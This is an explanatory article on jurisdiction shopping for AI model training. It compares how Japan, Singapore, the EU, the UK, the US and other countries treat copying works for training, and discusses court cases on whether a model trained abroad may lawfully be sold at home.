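# Jurisdiction shopping for AI model training and the enforceability of rules on training

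## Why does it matter where an AI model is trained?

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot or an image generator, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. A developer produces them in a training run, in which computers work through an enormous number of examples and adjust the weights as they go. The run takes place in a data centre in a particular country, and countries have different rules about what a developer may do during it. Copying copyrighted books and photographs to train a model may be lawful in one country and an infringement in another. Some governments also impose safety duties on the development of the most powerful models, while others regulate only how people use them.

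A trained model's weights are a file that can be moved anywhere, so a developer can in principle train where the law is loosest and then sell the model somewhere stricter. Jurisdiction shopping means choosing where to carry out an activity because of the law that applies there. Shipowners do it when they register a vessel in a foreign country whose rules suit them.

### How a model gets made, and where

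General-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, are built in several stages, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages. Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, is a useful example because a lawsuit put much of its history on record. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, an English company, over the use of Getty's photographs, and the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) sets out the facts.

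A developer needs examples before it can train a model. For Stable Diffusion, they came from LAION, a non-profit organisation registered in Hamburg, which built its datasets by filtering Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The dataset behind the model, LAION-5B, was a list of 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each with the image's caption. The images themselves stayed on the servers of whoever had published them, including Getty. The project therefore involved a German association and websites in many countries before any training began.

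According to Stability, the training process then saved a copy of each image to storage the company rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and made further temporary copies in the memory of the chips that did the training. Copyright disputes over training are largely about copies like these. Developers also clean the data they collect. According to *Location Is All You Need* (Rättzén, 2024), a law review article on copyright and the location of training, they usually filter out low-quality, irrelevant or harmful material, put the rest into a consistent format and, for text, split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. None of these steps has to happen in the country where the data came from or where the model is trained.

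A training run starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers in the network. As the network processes the data, software repeatedly adjusts the weights to better meet a target set by engineers, which for a language model is usually to predict the next word. GPT-3, a 2020 language model from the American company OpenAI, has 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. A run's size is usually measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations such as additions and multiplications. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. Some laws set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which their duties apply.

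Work on that scale needs many specialised chips, which a developer can rent. Stability let two researchers from the German university group that had designed the underlying model connect over the internet to a cluster of AWS machines outside the United Kingdom. Stability and the university were in different countries, and the chips belonged to an American supplier and could have been almost anywhere. Stability maintained throughout that training took place on that cluster. Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped the part of its claim that depended on it, so the judge did not have to decide where the training had happened.

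A finished model is often fine-tuned, which means training it further on new data to adapt it to a narrower task or change its behaviour. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that people can fine-tune a model without knowing how its makers built it, and that the makers need not know who is doing so or why. The fine-tuner doesn't always need the original data either, though Rättzén notes an exception for developers who mix old data with new to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned. Anyone with the skill could download Stable Diffusion, for example, and train it further at home. It can therefore be misleading to speak of a single place where a model was trained, since there may be several, under different owners.

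The step that makes jurisdiction shopping conceivable is the transfer of the weights. If each of GPT-3's 175 billion numbers takes up two bytes, the whole model comes to about 350 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Stable Diffusion was much smaller; Stability advertised it as running in under ten gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card. The training data does not have to travel with the weights, because running a model makes no use of it. (Some models can nonetheless reproduce pieces of what they learned from, a problem known as memorisation.)

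Customers then either download the model or use it through a web service. In August 2022 the code and weights of Stable Diffusion went up on two public websites, and people in the UK could download them and run the model on their own computers. Stability also offered DreamStudio, a web service that ran on machines outside the UK, so customers could request and receive pictures without the weights entering the UK. By October 2022 Stability was reporting more than 200,000 downloads, and its chief executive put DreamStudio's users at over 1.5 million. A company can also keep a model for its own staff, which is called internal deployment, and then another country has no sale to attach a condition to.

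### Whose law applies

When the work of training a model is spread across countries, the law has to connect each act to a country. It starts from the principle of territoriality. *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a guide for American judges from the American Society of International Law, sets out the general form of this principle, which is that a country may regulate what happens within its borders. In copyright, the principle also means that a country's law governs only acts done in that country. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, a photographer holds separate national rights rather than one worldwide copyright, and the law of the country where she claims protection determines how far each right goes. If a developer copies her picture in a country that permits such copying, her rights at home do not cover that copying.

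It is usually easy to say where a copy was made, since a download to a server in a given country is a copy made in that country. Rättzén finds more doubt when the person giving the instruction is in one country and the server is in another, because both countries may then have a claim to regulate the act. Canada's Supreme Court, for instance, has treated the locations of the content provider, host server, intermediaries and end user as relevant connections for internet transmissions. The same doubt arises when researchers at a German university direct work on a rented cluster abroad.

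A state can also act on bases other than territory. It may regulate its own nationals abroad and, in some circumstances, foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. How much this helps depends on which power the state is trying to use. Ryngaert (2021) explains in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* that lawyers distinguish three kinds of jurisdiction because different rules apply to each.

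- Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make a rule. The United States applies its income tax to its citizens wherever they live, so an American who has moved to Lisbon still has American tax law to obey.
- Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to hear a case. Someone whose imported heater catches fire will want to sue the foreign manufacturer at home, and whether she can depends on the manufacturer's ties to the place. American courts ask if an absent defendant has "minimum contacts" there.
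- Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience. A court can have a debtor's house sold to pay a judgment, but it cannot send its officers to seize a house in another country.

A state can have one of these powers and lack another. The American Society of International Law gives the example of a United States court that may apply American law and hear a dispute but cannot seize property abroad to satisfy its judgment. Conversely, American courts may enforce a foreign judgment against assets in the United States even if they could not have heard the original case.

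A government could pass a law covering every training run its own companies carry out anywhere in the world, and its courts could hear a case against a company that broke it. But its inspectors could not enter a data centre abroad without the host country's consent. It would have to enforce the law through whatever the company has within the government's reach, such as bank accounts, offices or customers.

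### Rules on training and rules on release

A training-stage rule is a legal duty governing how a developer trains a model, whether or not anyone releases it. A deployment-stage rule applies when someone sells, offers or uses the model. Location matters far more for training-stage rules, because training can take place out of sight in another country, while a sale to local customers necessarily takes place within the jurisdiction.

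Getty's lawsuit claimed that Stability had unlawfully copied photographs to train its model, and that some of the images the model produced were themselves infringements. Getty dropped both claims before the end of the trial. It dropped the training claim because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK. It dropped the outputs claim because Stability had blocked the prompts in question, which gave Getty most of what it wanted. Where the model was trained played no part in that second decision.

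Safety rules can also apply to either training or deployment. Suppose a government worries that models could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. A training-stage rule could require developers to remove the relevant material from the data before training begins. There is a technical case for this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of data for pretraining, the first and usually the largest part of training, greatly affects what a system can do and tends to do. A deployment-stage rule could instead let developers train as they like but require anyone offering a model to the public to test it and block requests for help making dangerous pathogens.

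Governments have not settled on one approach. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the UK chose to regulate the use of AI through its existing regulators and, unlike the EU, did not regulate the development of the most advanced models. Ritchie and colleagues think this leaves a gap and propose a regulator to oversee such development. Wang and colleagues lean against rules aimed at the model itself. They argue that because a general-purpose model has no single purpose, such rules must rely largely on technical properties such as its size or the computation used to train it, which are often poor proxies for harm. This is a fair objection to many model-level rules, but it is weaker for rules that address dangers arising before release. For example, a rule that takes effect when a model is sold cannot prevent a thief from copying the weights from the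 developer's servers the day after training ends.

### Being abroad for other reasons

Training a model abroad is weak evidence that its developer was trying to escape a rule. Training needs electricity, land and chips, and developers go where these are available or cheap. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, writes that American and Chinese technology companies have pledged billions of dollars to South-east Asia because they want land, power and a foothold in its growing digital markets. Stability said that it used the AWS cluster to offer computing to academic and non-profit researchers, a purpose unconnected with copyright.

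Chinese developers are harder to classify. Washington restricts the export of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies can rent the same chips remotely in data centres elsewhere. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) describes some of them trying to reserve more before the United States restricts such rentals. People in the data-centre business told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many firms now train abroad and run the finished models at home. In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used a cluster in Thailand to train its Kimi K3 model. According to Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("The risks for Chinese companies using South-east Asian computing power are rising"), such renting is mostly legal because American export rules apply to the physical movement of chips.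 It can be illegal if, for example, a company on a US blacklist rents restricted chips without a licence, or a customer uses a shell company to hide its identity.

That opening is narrowing. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) reported in November that Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand faced tighter American restrictions. By 1 December, Nvidia had told partners in the region of a temporary halt to shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*.

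These firms clearly chose their location because of a law, so in a loose sense they are shopping for a jurisdiction. But that law is an American one that restricts where chips may go, and it does not regulate how anyone trains a model. The episode suggests that companies can run training from another country and will do so when they have enough to gain. It does not show that copyright law has led any company to move its training, or that a safety rule would. Showing either would require evidence of motive, such as a move soon after a change in the law, or a choice of country that power, chips or price could not explain.

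Rättzén thinks developers can easily move servers and staff, and argues that current copyright law leaves a loophole for those who do. Can a developer avoid copyright limits on training by choosing where to train, and still sell the model in the countries that set those limits? If so, could developers avoid safety requirements on training runs in the same way?

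## What do different countries allow developers to copy for training?

In most countries, a company that copies a protected work to train a model infringes copyright unless the owner agrees or the law makes an exception. American courts may apply fair use, a general defence that they weigh case by case, whereas the European Union has specific exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of text, images or other data (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

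Countries that permit data mining can differ widely in how much freedom they give developers. A copyright exception may cover any company or only non-commercial researchers, and it may require lawful access to the material. Some laws let owners opt out by declaring, usually in machine-readable form, that nobody may mine the work. Others override even a signed contract that forbids mining.

An example helps in comparing them. Suppose a company is training a commercial language model, has no licences, and wants to copy three collections:

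- **A news archive.** Anyone can read it free online, but the publisher has opted out. Its terms of use forbid AI training, and so does its robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which parts of a website to stay out of.
- **Bought books.** The company has lawfully bought 100,000 printed books and plans to scan them.
- **A pirated library.** The company would download e-books from a website it knows to be illegal.

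Assume that all the copying takes place in the country whose law is under discussion.

### Japan

Japan has a reputation as the most permissive country for training because of Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, which took effect in 2019. According to the English text in *Copyright Law of Japan*, published by CRIC, a Japanese copyright information centre, the article lets anyone exploit a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it nor to let someone else enjoy them. One of the listed examples is data analysis, which includes extracting, comparing, classifying or otherwise statistically analysing elements of a large number of works.

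Japan's exception for "non-enjoyment" uses follows from what its copyright law protects. The *Copyright Act* (1970), in the government-hosted translation on Japanese Law Translation, defines a work as a creatively produced expression of thoughts or sentiments. Unlike a reader, someone who counts how often each word occurs in ten thousand novels does not enjoy that expression. *The Flexible Copyright Exception for 'Non-Enjoyment' Purposes*, a scholarly article on the provision, explains the theory that a use without enjoyment does not reduce the owner's opportunities to earn money from the work, and so lies outside the proper scope of copyright. On this theory, it makes no difference whether the user is a university or a company, and the exception covers commercial mining.

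Article 30-4 contains no opt-out, does not mention contracts, and does not require a lawful source. The lack of a lawful-source requirement looks deliberate. The legislature at least knew how to write one, because Article 30, on private copying, excludes people who knowingly record music or video from an infringing transmission.

The two main limits are the enjoyment test itself and a proviso that removes the permission where the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the nature or purpose of the work or the circumstances of the use. The proviso's wording is vague, and in 2024 the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright policy, published guidance on how it interprets those words.

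According to the guidance, a developer can have two purposes at once. If it trains a model on an illustrator's pictures so that the model will reproduce their creative expression, it is analysing data but also intends people to enjoy that expression, so the exception does not apply. Imitating a style is different, because copyright does not protect style as such. Overfitting, where a model matches its training examples so closely that it can reproduce them, is a harder case. WIPR's *Is Japan Still A Machine Learning Paradise*, an intellectual property magazine article, reports that the exception may still cover a developer who did not intend this, depending on the facts, including any evidence of intent in the outputs and the prompts behind them. The guidance applies the same analysis to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up documents when a user asks a question and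 builds its answer from them.

The agency's main example for the proviso is a database that its owner sells for data analysis. A developer who copies it without paying takes what the owner is selling. Under the guidance, the proviso may also cover a developer who gets around a website's block on AI crawlers, if there is reason to think that the publisher sells or will sell its content as a dataset. An objection to training does not by itself bring copying under the proviso.

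The guidance also urges developers not to collect material from sites they know host pirated copies, and warns that those who do are more likely to be held responsible if the model later produces infringing output. It does not declare the training copy itself unlawful. As WIPR points out, the guidance isn't legally binding, and the courts will make the final decision.

Some of these questions have already reached court. In August 2025 the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun sued Perplexity, an American AI search company, in the Tokyo District Court, and Nikkei and Asahi Shimbun sued later that month. All three allege that Perplexity copied their articles to answer users' questions, and Nikkei and Asahi also allege that it ignored their robots.txt instructions. Enjoyment is easier to argue here than in a training case because a user may read the answer instead of the article. A judgment could clarify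 the legal effect of a technical block without deciding whether developers may train on the same articles.

The company in the example may scan the books it bought and train on them if it isn't trying to reproduce their expression. It can probably copy the news archive too, despite the opt-out, unless the publisher sells the archive for data analysis or is preparing to. Whether it may copy the pirated library is uncertain. Article 30-4 doesn't expressly exclude pirated copies, but a court could decide that taking books from a known pirate site unreasonably prejudices the copyright owners.

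Japan does not let developers copy anything they like, although people often say it does. Its copyright exception is unusually generous about the purpose of copying and about who may do it, but a developer can lose the exception by aiming to reproduce protected expression or by taking a dataset that is for sale. Copyright also still applies to what a finished model produces. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, makes this last point about liberal regimes in general and argues that training may not be the most effective stage at which to protect creators. Meta has an obvious interest in that argument, but the legal point is sound, because permission to train on a novel does not include permission to publish a copy of it.

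### Singapore

Singapore's exception is more explicit about machine learning. Section 244 of the Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis". The Act's definition includes using a work as an example to improve how a computer program functions. Singapore's intellectual property office lists machine learning training among the covered uses, according to Mondaq's *Copyright infringement defence for AI machine learning*. Companies may rely on the exception for commercial purposes.

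*Text and data mining in Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, lists the conditions in section 244(2). The developer must make the copy for computational data analysis, or to prepare the work for it, and may not use the copy for anything else. It may supply the copy to others only for verifying the results or for collaborative research or study related to the analysis. It must have lawful access to the material it copies from. The last condition covers source copies that are themselves infringing.

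Singapore's lawful access requirement bars users from getting around a paywall or entering a database by breaching its terms of use. Trina Ha, chief legal counsel at the country's intellectual property office, gives both examples in Asia IP's *Computational data analysis exception in Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 a game changer*.

Publishers can't defeat the exception by writing "no data mining" into their terms. According to Legal Wires, a legal news site, section 187(1) cancels any part of a contract that would prevent or limit, even indirectly, computational data analysis that the Act permits. This is compatible with the second example if the terms that matter there are those governing access. On that reading, a database owner could require users to pay for an account but couldn't then forbid the analysis.

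Singapore's limit on supplying copies matters to anyone who builds datasets for others. A company that copies millions of articles under section 244 can train on them, but the section does not let it sell the copies to other developers. The same restriction applies to putting copies online, according to the statutory text reproduced by LawPlayer, a legal database. Japan's exception has no such restriction, because it covers any form of use that the purpose requires. It is less clear how Singapore's limits apply when a company pays a contractor to do the analysis. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026) discusses outsourcing, among other subjects.

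A developer can use an infringing source copy if it doesn't know that the copy is infringing. If the copy came from a flagrantly infringing website, the developer must also show that it did not know, and could not reasonably have known, what kind of site it was. A developer can also use infringing copies when they are necessary for a purpose that the government has prescribed. Creative First, a film-industry advocacy site, calls the resulting protection for rights holders "exceedingly thin" because a user can plead ignorance. That is a reasonable worry about a careless developer, but pleading ignorance would not help the company in the example, which knows where its e-books came from.

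Singapore also has a general fair use exception, with factors similar to the American ones. A developer that fails one of the conditions in section 244 can argue fair use instead, though it gives up the main advantage of the specific rule. According to InfoJustice, a site on copyright policy, Singapore's earlier flexible exception may already have protected some computational uses, and the 2021 provision added certainty.

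Under section 244 in Singapore, the company may copy the news archive, because the publisher's opt-out has no force and the pages are free to read. It may also scan the books it bought, but it may not rely on section 244 to copy the pirated library. Singapore therefore gives developers more protection than Japan against publishers' objections, but less freedom in choosing sources. In *Coming Up in Singapore*, the law firm Bird & Bird judged the regime much more permissive than the EU's in 2021, when the legislation was pending.

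### The European Union

The EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market has two exceptions for text and data mining. For both, it defines mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities, libraries and museums, copy works they have lawful access to in order to mine them for scientific research. Owners cannot opt out, and Article 7 makes contract terms that forbid this copying unenforceable. A company cannot use the exception simply by calling its work research, because a research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or pursue a public-interest mission recognised by a member state. An organisation also does not qualify if a company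 has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

Article 4 is the exception that matters to commercial developers. It lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for mining, for any purpose, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The exception does not apply if the owner has expressly reserved the right "in an appropriate manner". The directive gives machine-readable means as an example for material on the public internet. Owners can also rule out mining by contract, because Article 7 does not protect this exception from contracts.

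What counts as a machine-readable reservation has been disputed. Software can read a robots.txt file. A sentence in a website's terms of use is written for people, although a language model can now read it too. Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* describes courts in Hamburg and Amsterdam taking different approaches, one treating the reservation as a declaration to people and the other as an instruction to machines. Biga favours the opt-out system but thinks it works only with clear criteria and standardised signals. Without them, publishers can't be sure their objections count, and developers can't be sure they have respected every valid one.

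A more basic question was whether Article 4 covers generative AI at all. The 2019 directive predates chatbots like ChatGPT, and lawmakers arguably had in mind software that finds patterns in texts, not software that learns to write competing ones. The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union raises this question, though awkwardly.

Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, sued Google Ireland in Budapest. It alleged that Google had used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and had reproduced them in Gemini's answers. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes Like Company's example, an article about a singer's wish to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When asked for a summary, Gemini added a pool, with dimensions, that the article never mentioned. Like Company relied on a separate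 right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in its articles.

The Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, two of them about training. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court independently, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he recommended that the Court decline to answer the training questions. In his view, nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Training was also not an "online use" of a press publication, he reasoned, so the right that the company relied on did not cover it.

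Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, concludes that developers reproduce protected works when they use them for training, so they need an exception, and that Article 4 generally provides one. He checks this reading against the three-step test, which limits copyright exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work and do not unreasonably prejudice the owner. He finds that none of the three steps requires a narrower interpretation of Article 4.

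Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, a German summary of the opinion, explains that under Szpunar's reading a developer still may not take material from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large online collections of unauthorised copies), or get around technical protection. It must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google's own Google-Extended control as ways to opt out. Even a reservation in a site's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it. He points to the summary of training data that the EU's AI Act requires from providers of general-purpose models as a way for owners to check whether developers comply.

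The Court had not ruled by early December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation. Szpunar's opinion does not bind the judges, and he warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. The judgment may well leave the question of training unsettled, because if the judges accept his main advice, they will decide the case on Gemini's answers alone.

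On Szpunar's reading, the company in the example cannot copy the news archive unless the publisher withdraws its opt-out. It cannot copy the pirated library either, because it must have lawful access to what it copies. It can copy the bought books unless the rightsholders have reserved their rights, which they can also do in a printed book. Penguin Random House, one of the largest publishers, began adding a reservation to its copyright pages in 2024. A company scanning books in the EU would have to check each book's copyright page, which it would not have to do in Japan or Singapore.

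### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU without adopting the 2019 directive and still relies on an older exception. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, in force since 2014, lets a person with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis done solely for non-commercial research. The researcher must acknowledge the source unless that is impractical. Contract terms that forbid such copying are unenforceable. Passing the copy to someone else without the owner's permission, or using it for another purpose, infringes copyright.

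This doesn't help a commercial developer, so the company in the example needs a licence for the news archive, the bought books and the pirated library. Buying a book gives the company the right to read, lend or resell that copy, but not to scan it for a commercial model. This is why the place of training mattered so much in Getty's lawsuit against Stability AI. If Getty had shown that Stability copied its photographs in the UK, Stability could hardly have defended the copying as non-commercial research, because its image generator was a commercial product.

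The UK government has considered loosening the law. In a consultation opened in December 2024, it favoured an exception much like the EU's, which would let companies copy works for training unless rights holders opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers campaigned against the plan. Of those who answered through the online questionnaire, 88% wanted developers to obtain licences in all cases, and 3% supported the government's preferred option. In its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, the government said that it no longer preferred that option, but it did not commit to another reform, so section 29A remained the rule.

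### The United States

American law has no exception written for data mining. Section 107 of the Copyright Act permits fair use and gives courts four factors to weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of the work was used, and the effect on the market for it. Commercial use counts against a developer but does not rule out fair use. A "transformative" use, one that serves a new purpose or adds something new, counts in the developer's favour.

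An opt-out has no formal status under the fair use factors. Fair use also does not automatically override a contract, so a publisher may have a separate claim against a developer that agreed to its terms. Because the defence depends on the facts, a developer cannot tell from the statute alone whether a particular training run is lawful. It has to compare its conduct with decided cases, few of which so far involve AI.

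Two California judges ruled on the training of large language models within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had gathered for its Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. It had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was highly transformative and a fair use. He held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use because each digital copy replaced a paper one.

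He treated the pirated copies separately. Anthropic had used them to build a permanent central library and never trained on some of them, and he held that a lawful later use did not excuse the piracy. The company settled the remaining claims for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of nearly half a million works, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from shadow libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria also found fair use, but for a much narrower reason. He thought the effect on the market for the authors' books mattered most, and that a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if it never reproduced their sentences. Under this theory, known as market dilution, training without permission would be unlawful in many cases. The authors lost because they had barely argued the point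 and offered no meaningful evidence for it.

The judges openly disagreed about the threat of competing works. Alsup had compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. Chhabria thought the comparison did not fit, because a model can let one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time. They also treated piracy differently. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads in light of their ultimate purpose, training, and did not hold that their source alone defeated fair use. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

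The next major ruling, from a higher court, went against the developer. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, the research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judgment. ROSS's contractor produced about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from judgments. The contractor's staff drew on thousands of headnotes to write the questions. The trial judge found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 of the headnotes.

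On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld that decision. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had copied creative material for a highly similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. It advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. ROSS lost even though its search engine never showed users the headnotes, only passages from judgments, which are free of copyright.

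The ruling shows that a developer can be liable for what it copies into the training material even when nothing protected comes out of the product. However, *ROSS* does not reject *Bartz*. The opinion states that ROSS's system was not generative AI and created no new expression, whereas the ability to produce new text was central to Alsup's finding that training was transformative. The Third Circuit covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, so its decisions do not bind courts in California, where many AI companies have their headquarters.

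*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, a non-profit that supports authors who want their work widely shared, argues that the court misapplied the doctrine of merger. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that can be put in only a few ways, which may be true of a legal rule stated in one sentence. If this criticism is right, many headnotes were never protected, and the case is a weaker guide to how courts should treat novels or journalism.

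For the company in the example, the bought books are the safest choice because Alsup approved almost exactly that conduct, though a different judge could accept evidence of market dilution. Using the pirated library is dangerous. The company could cite *Kadrey* in its defense, but *Bartz* led to a very large payment. The law on using the news archive is unsettled, and the result may depend on what the model is for. A chatbot that readers use in place of the newspaper looks more like ROSS's search engine than a coding tool does.

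### Israel, Australia, India, South Korea and China

Israel is close to the permissive end because of fair use. In December 2022 its Ministry of Justice issued an opinion that training will usually be fair use under the Copyright Act 2007, except when a developer trains only on one author's works in order to compete with that author. The opinion covers training but not the model's output, and courts can depart from it. The company could probably use the bought books and the news archive, but it is less clear whether it could use the pirated library.

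Australia's Copyright Act 1968 permits fair dealing only for listed purposes, such as research or study, criticism and news reporting, and none of them fits commercial model training well. In October 2025 the government ruled out an exception for text and data mining. The company should assume it needs a licence for all three collections.

In India, section 52 of the Copyright Act 1957 permits fair dealing for private or personal use, including research, and for criticism and reporting. Whether that covers commercial training is one of the issues in a lawsuit that the news agency ANI brought against OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024. In December 2025, a government committee proposed giving developers an automatic licence to train on any work they had lawfully accessed. Developers would pay royalties, and copyright owners could not refuse. Under that plan, the company could use the news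 archive and the bought books but not the pirated library. Until such a plan becomes law, the existing exception applies and its scope remains uncertain.

South Korea has a general fair use provision, Article 35-5 of its Copyright Act. It permits uses that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests, and its list of factors resembles the American one. Lawmakers have proposed a specific data-mining exception several times since 2020 but have not passed one. A company would therefore have to show that its copying of each collection was fair use, which would be hardest for a pirated library.

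China's Copyright Law has no express exception for commercial data mining. The uses permitted by Article 24, such as personal study and limited copying for scientific research, are a poor fit for a company that copies whole collections. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI also require providers of services to the public in China to use training data from lawful sources and not to infringe others' intellectual property rights. This fairly clearly rules out the pirated library, but the other two collections remain uncertain because the measures do not specify when training infringes copyright.

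### The three collections compared

The company has the least reason to move for the pirated library, because no country here clearly permits its use. At best, the company could hope for a favourable reading of Japan's proviso or American fair use. A British or Australian developer would have a strong reason to train on the bought books elsewhere, but an EU developer would have much less reason to do so. The EU differs most from Japan and Singapore on the news archive, because the publisher's opt-out is decisive in the EU, has no effect in Singapore and rarely matters in Japan.

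"Yes" in the table means that the company may copy the collection for commercial training without a licence.

| Where the copying happens | News archive, owner opted out | Bought books | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Probably, unless sold for data analysis | Yes, if not meant to reproduce their expression | Uncertain |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | No, if the company knows |
| European Union | No | Yes, unless rights reserved | No |
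| United Kingdom | No | No | No |
| United States | Unsettled | Probably | Courts differ; high risk |
| Israel | Probably | Probably | Unclear |
| Australia | No | No | No |
| India | Unsettled | Unsettled | Probably not |
| South Korea | Unsettled | Unsettled | Probably not |
| China | Unsettled | Unsettled | No |

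## Is it lawful to train a model in one country and sell it in another?

It is currently lawful in the UK to sell a model trained abroad, as long as all the copying took place abroad in a country that permits it and the finished model contains no copies of the works it was trained on. This follows from the High Court's November 2025 judgment in Getty Images v Stability AI, which is under appeal.

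Suppose a British developer has bought 100,000 books that it is not allowed to scan at home. It ships them to Singapore, scans them and trains a model there, and then sells the model to customers in Britain. It has to scan the books in Singapore too, because scanning them in London would mean copying them in Britain.

### The argument for training offshore

Anupam Chander, a law professor, put the question in a 2025 report for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. As quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he asked whether a company could train on unlicensed works where the law permits it and then deploy the model in a second jurisdiction without liability there, even if the second jurisdiction would have imposed liability for the same training at home. Rättzén concludes that it could. The argument has four steps:

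1. A country's copyright law governs only the copying done in that country. The developer makes all its copies in Singapore, so Singapore's law decides whether they are lawful.
2. Singapore's law permits them.
3. The developer brings home a file of weights. If training adjusted those numbers without leaving a copy of any book in them, the file is not a copy of the books.
4. Copyright owners control particular acts, such as copying a work or distributing copies of it. Selling a file that contains no copy is not one of those acts, so the sale in Britain infringes nothing.

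If developers could lawfully train a model in one country and sell it in another, a novelist would lose any power to refuse the training or charge for it, which is what most of the current disputes are about. But she may still have a claim in Britain if the model reproduces her novel for a reader in Manchester, wherever the training took place. Rättzén therefore goes too far in writing that copyright protection would become worthless.

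In a submission to the US Patent and Trademark Office that Rättzén quotes, OpenAI warned that copyright barriers to training could "drive innovation to a foreign jurisdiction with relaxed copyright constraints". A company lobbying for lighter rules has a reason to say this whether or not it plans to relocate.

The argument can fail if the developer unintentionally made some copies at home, if the weights contain copies after all, or if the country where the developer sells the model has a special rule for imports, as the UK does.

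### Staff in one country, servers in another

A copy is normally made where the machine that stores it is. But few developers would want to move all their engineers to Singapore. They would rather have their engineers connect to the servers from London or San Francisco.

In *Subafilms v. MGM-Pathé* (1994), the owners of rights in the Beatles film *Yellow Submarine* complained that a Hollywood studio had authorised another company to sell the film on video abroad. The studio had given that authorisation in the United States, where copyright law gives owners the exclusive right "to do and to authorize" certain acts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected the claim, holding that authorising an act infringes American copyright only if the act itself does, and that selling videos in other countries does not. By the same reasoning, a manager in San Francisco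 can approve a training run in Singapore without infringing US copyright.

In *Curb v. MCA Records* (1995), a federal court in Tennessee declined to follow *Subafilms*, pointing out that a modern pirate can start the presses in a distant country by sending a fax. The concern is real, and it applies even more to someone who can start a thousand chips abroad by pressing a key. But the Tennessee court was a trial court, and *Subafilms* binds the federal courts where many AI companies are based.

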